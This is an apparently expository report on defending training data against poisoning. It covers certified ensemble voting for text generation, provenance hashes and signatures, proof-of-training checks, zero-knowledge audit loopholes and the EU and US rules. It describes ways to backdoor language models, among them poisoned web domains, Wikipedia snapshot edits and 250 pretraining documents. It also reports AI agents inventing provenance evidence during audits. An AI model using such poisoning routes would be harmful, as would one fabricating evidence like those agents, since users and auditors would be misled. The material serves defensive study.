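Each token in generated text depends on those before it, so a voting certificate for the tenth token guarantees nothing if poison could have changed the third. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore have all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The radius for a passage is the smallest radius of any token in it.

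Ghitu and Wicker certify two properties of a model's response. A response is stable against k changes to the training data if those changes could not alter any of its tokens, and valid if they could not produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to guarantee because it allows harmless rewording. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply about cleaning products, with 12 votes for "You", six for "To" and two for "Mix", which would begin a dangerous recipe. An attacker needs to switch four votes to put "To" ahead but six to put "Mix" ahead. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), is meant to find the number of switches needed for the harmful token by taking votes from the leading tokens until the harmful one overtakes them.

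Their largest test involved a model that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. They counted every tool call other than the ensemble's own as harmful. The median radius was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

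The 0.5% figure is open to doubt because TPA's formula, as printed, gives the total votes the harmful output has when it draws level with the leader, including those it started with, instead of the number of votes that have to change. If the leader has 12 votes and the harmful output has 8, switching 3 is enough, but the formula gives 10. When only two outputs receive votes, the formula gives half the number of models, however close the vote is. A median of 249 from 500 models could therefore reflect near-unanimous votes or narrow ones. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the true median could be much lower.

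The other headline result, a guarantee covering eight tokens, comes from models trained on human preferences between pairs of replies. With 20 parts, the standard voting certificate and an improved voting rule, about the first eight tokens were provably stable against one change to the training data. Against nine changes, the average was between 0.8 and 1.3 tokens. In a separate result for validity, TPA ruled out the harmful reply for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and for eight or nine tokens against nine changes. The doubt about the formula applies only to the validity figures.

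Running the 500 tool-calling models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all in parallel would cut this to 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the reported median radius fell to 163.

These guarantees apply only to the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining data could affect every vote.

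### Measuring how few changes would matter

An owner can also ask how fragile a dataset is under ordinary training. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a dataset's robustness for a given input as the smallest number of training labels an attacker would have to change for a linear classifier to be able to fit all the labels and give the input the attacker's chosen class. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, the researchers found a 0 that a classifier could label as a 4 after two training labels were changed.

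They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers with two classes. A fast general method would also solve vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, for which no fast method is known.

Gupta and colleagues therefore calculate lower and upper limits. For the lower limit, they divide the dataset into small parts, solve each one exactly and add the results. If three parts need one, zero and two changes, the whole set needs at least three, because any classifier that fits the whole set also has to fit each part. For the upper limit, a modified training procedure searches for a set of label changes that changes the prediction. Across 15 public datasets, average robustness was as low as 3%.

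The lower limit is guaranteed only for linear classifiers that fit every label after the changes. Ordinary training allows some errors, so fewer changes might be enough to alter the classifier's prediction. The calculation is also useful when there is no attacker. Someone refused a loan could ask which few label changes would have reversed the decision, and contest it if any of those labels are wrong.

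Kim's audit applies the same idea to a statistical estimate, such as the effect of a medical treatment. The analyst lists plausible records that someone could add and limits how many may come from each contributor or site. If the fitted models stay fixed, adding k records to n existing ones moves the estimate by

(d₁ + … + d_k) / (n + k)

where d_j is the gain from record j, which measures how strongly it pulls in the chosen direction. For example, adding records with gains of 300 and 200 to a set of 998 moves the estimate by 0.5. Taking the records with the largest gains, and skipping any that would exceed a limit, gives the exact worst case as long as the groups are nested, like contributors within sites. The audit then reports the fewest additions that would push the estimate past a threshold, such as zero.

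Kim tested this on a study of 1,566 people that estimated that quitting smoking increased weight gain over ten years by 3.40 kg. Adding 16 selected records and refitting the models lowered the estimate by 1.34 kg or raised it by 1.48 kg, depending on the direction chosen. Adding 5% more records lowered the estimate to about 0.04 kg.

The exact result does not cover refitting the models, which an analyst would do in practice after receiving new records. In one illustration, the fixed calculation predicted that two additions would make a positive estimate negative, but a complete reanalysis required four. Kim also proves a limit on how far the estimate can move when the models are refitted. In the tests, this limit was typically at least 10,000 times the movement that attacks achieved, so it could hardly ever certify a real decision. The audit measures how easily someone could change a result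 and cannot show whether anyone has done so.

### Certified radii and attacks that work

These guarantees would cover some known attacks but not others. The dog-and-fish attack added a single picture, so a radius of one would cover it. The BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 altered 150 images, which can count as 300 additions and removals, far more than DPA's median radius of nine. A radius of 300 would require at least 600 models that all agree, each trained on about 83 images. The gap is smaller for label changes. The variant that trusts the images covered 392 changes for the median picture, and Jha and colleagues planted their backdoor with 1,000.

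These comparisons may understate the protection, because the attacks succeeded against single models and might need more poison to defeat an ensemble. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far beyond any radius they could certify. In the most vulnerable case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble of 20. But each model in the ensemble had only a twentieth of the single model's training steps, so weaker training may explain some of the difference.

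Certification is least practical for pretraining. To cover the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, an owner would need at least 500 models, even if the models always agreed. The 13-billion-parameter model in those experiments was trained on about 260 billion tokens. Dividing these among 500 models would leave 520 million tokens each. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the smallest model in the experiments had 600 million.

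## Records of where data came from and what official rules require

An owner who cannot find every poisoned example, or train enough models to outvote those the poison affects, can still ask where each example came from and who could have changed it. Provenance records are the direct evidence for claim A. They require no assumption about what poison looks like, but the owner must trust the people who supplied the data and wrote the records.

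### What a provenance record contains

The simplest record is a source list, which gives the web address, hospital or annotator behind each example and the date of collection. An access log records who later opened or changed the files. Anyone with permission to edit these records could falsify them, so owners protect them with cryptographic hashes and digital signatures.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, and changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an owner who has kept the hash can later check whether the file has changed.

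Hashes can protect the log as well. If r_i is the ith entry, the owner stores

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Each h_i depends on all the entries up to that point. Someone who rewrites the third entry therefore changes every hash from the third onwards, and an outsider who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice.

A digital signature on each entry shows who vouched for it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends combining these tools in a signed database that lets people add entries but not remove them. The owner signs the original data, and whoever revises it signs the revision. Even a cropped or resized image gets a new entry if the owner keeps it.

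Such a database also helps after someone has found poison. If one annotator planted 150 false deer labels and a reviewer recognises one, the reviewer can use its signature to find the other 149. But a valid signature doesn't show that the signer was honest, since all 150 false labels would have one.

### What a hash catches and what it misses

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, pointed out that a picture may change between the day the curator lists it and the day a user downloads it. They estimated that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M by buying expired domains for $60.

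A curator can keep swapped pictures out of a training set by publishing each original's hash with its address, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. A match is very strong evidence that the picture is the one the curator listed. But websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which also changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 collection of 3.3 million pictures and found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded about 62% of the available pictures, most of them presumably harmless, so a mismatch is weak evidence of poisoning.

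Poisoned data will still match its published hash if it was altered before the publisher calculated the hash. Carlini and colleagues studied this problem with Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots of its articles that developers use as training text. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it, even if a volunteer removes the edit from the website minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of articles this way. They suggested capturing articles in an unpredictable order or giving volunteers time to undo edits before an article enters the snapshot.

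Most of the attacks described so far could take place before anyone computes a hash of the data. The record would then list the poisoned data as original, whether it was a clean-label image posted online for a scraper to collect, a false label from a paid annotator or a poisoned document in a web crawl.

Hashes are more useful to a buyer who trusts an earlier version of the dataset, because the buyer can find every changed file by comparing the old and new hashes, without needing the old files.

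### Proving which data a model was trained on

A well-documented dataset is little help if the developer trained the model on other data. Statistical methods can test for signs that a model has memorised particular text, but they cannot reliably show that no other data was used. Cryptographic proofs of the entire training process can show this, but they have been too slow for large models.

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, proposed checking a random sample of training steps. A recording program runs alongside the training and does the following at each step:

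1. It records a hash of the training examples, along with short fingerprints of the model's parameters and of the optimiser's state. The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and its state usually includes running averages from earlier steps.
2. After the step, it records the new fingerprints.
3. It uses these records to generate a random number that determines whether to check the step. The developer has to commit to the result before learning the answer.
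4. If it checks the step, it repeats the calculation from the same starting point and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one with a hash.

The verifier confirms that each step began where the previous one ended and that the finished model's fingerprint appears in the chain. The verifier also needs the model's starting parameters.

The parameter fingerprint has to be quick to calculate but hard to evade. For each matrix of parameters θ, the program calculates θQ, where Q is a fixed matrix with l columns. Liu and Sharma prove that anyone who changes a row of θ without changing the fingerprint must alter at least l + 1 numbers in that row, so a developer cannot hide a change to only a few parameters.

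### Detection rates when 1% of steps are checked

Liu and Sharma trained language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They report that checking 1% of steps detected undeclared changes to the training data with "near-certainty" at every level that earlier research had found sufficient for effective poisoning. The changes included adding, removing and replacing text.

The proof explains how such infrequent checks can work. If undeclared data changes the optimiser's state, a check of that step will reveal it. When the program checks each step with probability p, the chance of detecting at least one of k altered steps is at least

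1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, this gives the following values.

| Altered steps | Minimum chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 250 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of altered steps, not the number of poisoned documents. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor would have a 91.9% chance of detection if each appeared in a different step, and a lower chance if several shared a step. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma spread their changes evenly over the training run, so the near-certain detection they report may not apply to changes concentrated in a few steps.

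They also argue that a dishonest developer would need about 100 full training runs for one to pass the checks, but this is true only if the developer alters about 460 steps. If the developer alters ten, about nine runs in ten would pass. The protection against repeated attempts therefore comes from the rule that the verifier registers each run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

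The guarantee is much weaker for a change that leaves both the optimiser's state and the parameter fingerprint intact, because a check can then find the change only by comparing one randomly chosen parameter. If someone altered 1,000 of a model's 100 million parameters this way, a check would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the alteration. Liu and Sharma therefore rely on experiments for this case. They tried to alter a finished model's behaviour without disturbing its fingerprint, and comparing fingerprints exposed every alteration they report.

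The method slowed training by up to 19% and used up to 11% more memory on the 2-billion-parameter model. It also depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its output or extract its secrets. They asked an AI coding agent to produce a false certificate, and it failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit.

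### Why proof of training is not proof of clean data

A valid certificate from Liu and Sharma's system shows that the model learned from the declared data. If that data includes a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, training on it is an ordinary step that gives the same result when repeated. The developer might not know about the false label, or might have planted it and declared it openly.

The certificate also doesn't cover the model's history before the recorded run. Someone who fine-tunes a pretrained model can prove which fine-tuning examples they used, but the starting parameters may already contain a backdoor. The verifier can inspect those parameters, but that again requires searching a model for a backdoor.

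Proof of training is useful alongside other evidence. If an auditor has shown that a dataset contains at most 20 poisoned examples, the buyer of a model still needs to know that the developer used that dataset and added nothing to it. The record also includes a hash of every fixed-length passage, so when researchers later discover a poisoned document, the buyer can check whether the model trained on that exact text. This check would miss a reworded copy, which would have different hashes.

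### Certificates for secret models

Suppliers often want to keep both the model and its training data secret, but they can still use cryptography to prove facts about them. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model and data without disclosing them. The supplier then gives an auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. The statement might be that the supplier followed a specified training procedure and that the model is 95% accurate on the auditor's data.

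Luck and colleagues showed in July 2026 that such a certificate can be valid and still mislead. Their model that scored above 99% on the auditor's data and below 30% on fresh data could have passed an audit of this kind. The supplier would have trained it correctly and reported its score truthfully. The fault was in the training data, which the supplier had chosen with the auditor's data in view. The proof covers only the steps after that choice. Their theorem on statistical tests shows that adding such tests on the training data does not solve this problem.

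Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as described, and three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used public data, an option their designers had suggested. The other three resisted the attack. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography works in all nine. However, the schemes prove only how the model performed on one set of examples, and an auditor wants to know how it will perform in use.

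Their remedy is again to draw the auditor's data, here n fresh examples, only after the supplier has committed to the model. The supplier then proves the model's score on those examples. To certify an error rate of t, the auditor chooses a margin δ and passes the model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. The chance of rejecting a model whose true error rate is t or less, or of passing one whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ, is at most

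2e^(−2nδ²)

Suppose the target error rate is 5%, the margin is 2 percentage points and the auditor draws 10,000 examples. A model passes if it gets at most 7% of the sample wrong. A model with a true error rate above 9% then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The auditor cannot reuse the sample for a later audit, because the supplier has seen it.

The protocol from Luck and colleagues makes the accuracy claim trustworthy, but they say it does not try to detect poisoned data. A backdoored model could still pass without anyone cheating, as it could pass any accuracy test on ordinary examples.

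The auditor also can't protect the training data by drawing a fresh sample, because the supplier needs the data before there is a model to audit. Luck and colleagues suggest a form of provenance instead, in which each person signs their own record with a separate key and the supplier proves in zero knowledge that every training record has a valid signature. This would stop a supplier from inventing records unless it also controlled the keys. A contributor could still sign a poisoned record, and Luck and colleagues leave an efficient and provably secure version to future work.

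### Automated provenance audits

Much public data has no signed history, so anyone checking its origin has to look for outside evidence. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested whether AI agents could do this. The agents were looking for data to analyse in research, not for training, but a buyer of training data faces a similar question about an unfamiliar download.

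The researchers took real data on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They made altered versions that contradicted or exaggerated what the originals showed, and stored them where only the agents in the experiment could find them. Three commercial agents then researched the subjects under three conditions, with 150 runs in each. In the first, they received a short research request. In the second, they also had instructions to act as rigorous, sceptical scientists. In the third, they had the same instructions and carried out a provenance audit with five checks:

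- whether credible publications cite the dataset
- whether downloads, stars and similar marks suggest that other people use it
- whether it contains statistical anomalies, such as impossible values
- whether it agrees with other datasets on the same subject
- whether someone might have manipulated it deliberately

An attack counted as fully successful if the agent's report included the false findings without a warning, and partly successful if it included them with caveats or some sign of suspicion.

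| Condition | Used the altered data | Attack fully or partly successful | Agent flagged the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Scientist instructions | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Provenance audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

No attack fully succeeded with the audit in place. The flags include cases where the agent noticed a problem but blamed it on honest error. It identified deliberate manipulation in 58.7% of the audited runs. Treating a dataset as suspect if any of the three agents flagged it raised the detection rate to 96%. The agents also advised against using genuine datasets in three cases, a false positive rate of 2.0%, though the data in all three had real statistical anomalies.

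Agreement with other datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk verdict. In Gyevnár and colleagues' statistical model, a worse score on this check multiplied the odds of that verdict by about 648, compared with 145 for statistical anomalies and about 30 for each of the checks on publications and popularity. However, the audit's agents had reached the verdict by combining the five checks, so the figures show which checks the agents relied on most. These may differ from the checks that best separate altered data from genuine data.

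Comparing a dataset with related ones is a suitable way to detect this kind of attack because the alterations were meant to change the dataset's main finding. Targeted poisoning usually leaves such overall patterns almost unchanged.

Some of the outside evidence is also easy to fake. For example, three of the four data-sharing platforms in the study include the owner's own downloads in the total. Without the audit, agents sometimes invented evidence. One falsely claimed that the researchers behind an altered dataset had preregistered their study, and another falsely claimed that a peer-reviewed paper cited the dataset. An agent can verify a signature by calculation, which leaves less room for this kind of mistake than judging a description of the data.

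### What laws and guidance ask for

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to keep training data free of poisoning. It covers the data used to train high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must document where the data came from and how they collected, labelled and cleaned it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". It must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

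Article 15(5) names data poisoning and requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attempts to manipulate the training data. The provision begins with attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which fits an outsider who poisons an honest developer's data better than a developer who plants a backdoor in its own product.

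Neither article defines a test for the absence of poisoning or sets an acceptable detection rate or number of poisoned examples. A test could still come from technical standards, because under Article 40 a system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if it follows the official European standards that cover them.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

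The American documents are voluntary. NIST's 2025 guide, AI 100-2, classifies attacks and describes possible defences, including publishing hashes so that users can verify web downloads. It gives developers a common vocabulary but no procedure for showing that a dataset is free of poison. Such a procedure would be hard to reconcile with the result the guide cites on backdoors and natural features.

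The joint guidance on AI data security from the NSA and its partners covers certification in more detail. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance sets the goal of data free of malicious content, which amounts to claim A. Before taking in a dataset, users should verify this "as much as possible" and then sign the dataset, but the guidance names no test or threshold for the verification.

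They also advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate from dataset and model suppliers that their systems are free from "known compromised data". This assurance is much weaker than claim A, because a supplier who never looked for poison could sign it honestly. To make the certificate informative, a buyer would have to ask which lists of compromised data the supplier consulted, which scans it ran and what the results were.

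The University of York's guidance, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS, 2021), is about safety rather than security. It explains how to build a documented argument that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use. Developers set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data, then check the data against those requirements and record the results. AMLAS also calls for verification data that the development team has not used, which resembles the independent audit data that Luck and colleagues recommend.

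AMLAS requires balance because a system may perform badly on situations that are rare in its training data. A sign classifier, for example, needs enough pictures of each sign in rain and at night. The AMLAS requirements do not include a test for poisoning, and a dataset with a backdoor could still meet the balance requirement, as the balanced CIFAR-10 sets in Lin and colleagues' experiments did. The accuracy requirement is more relevant to poisoning because it covers wrong labels, but clean-label poison would satisfy it too.
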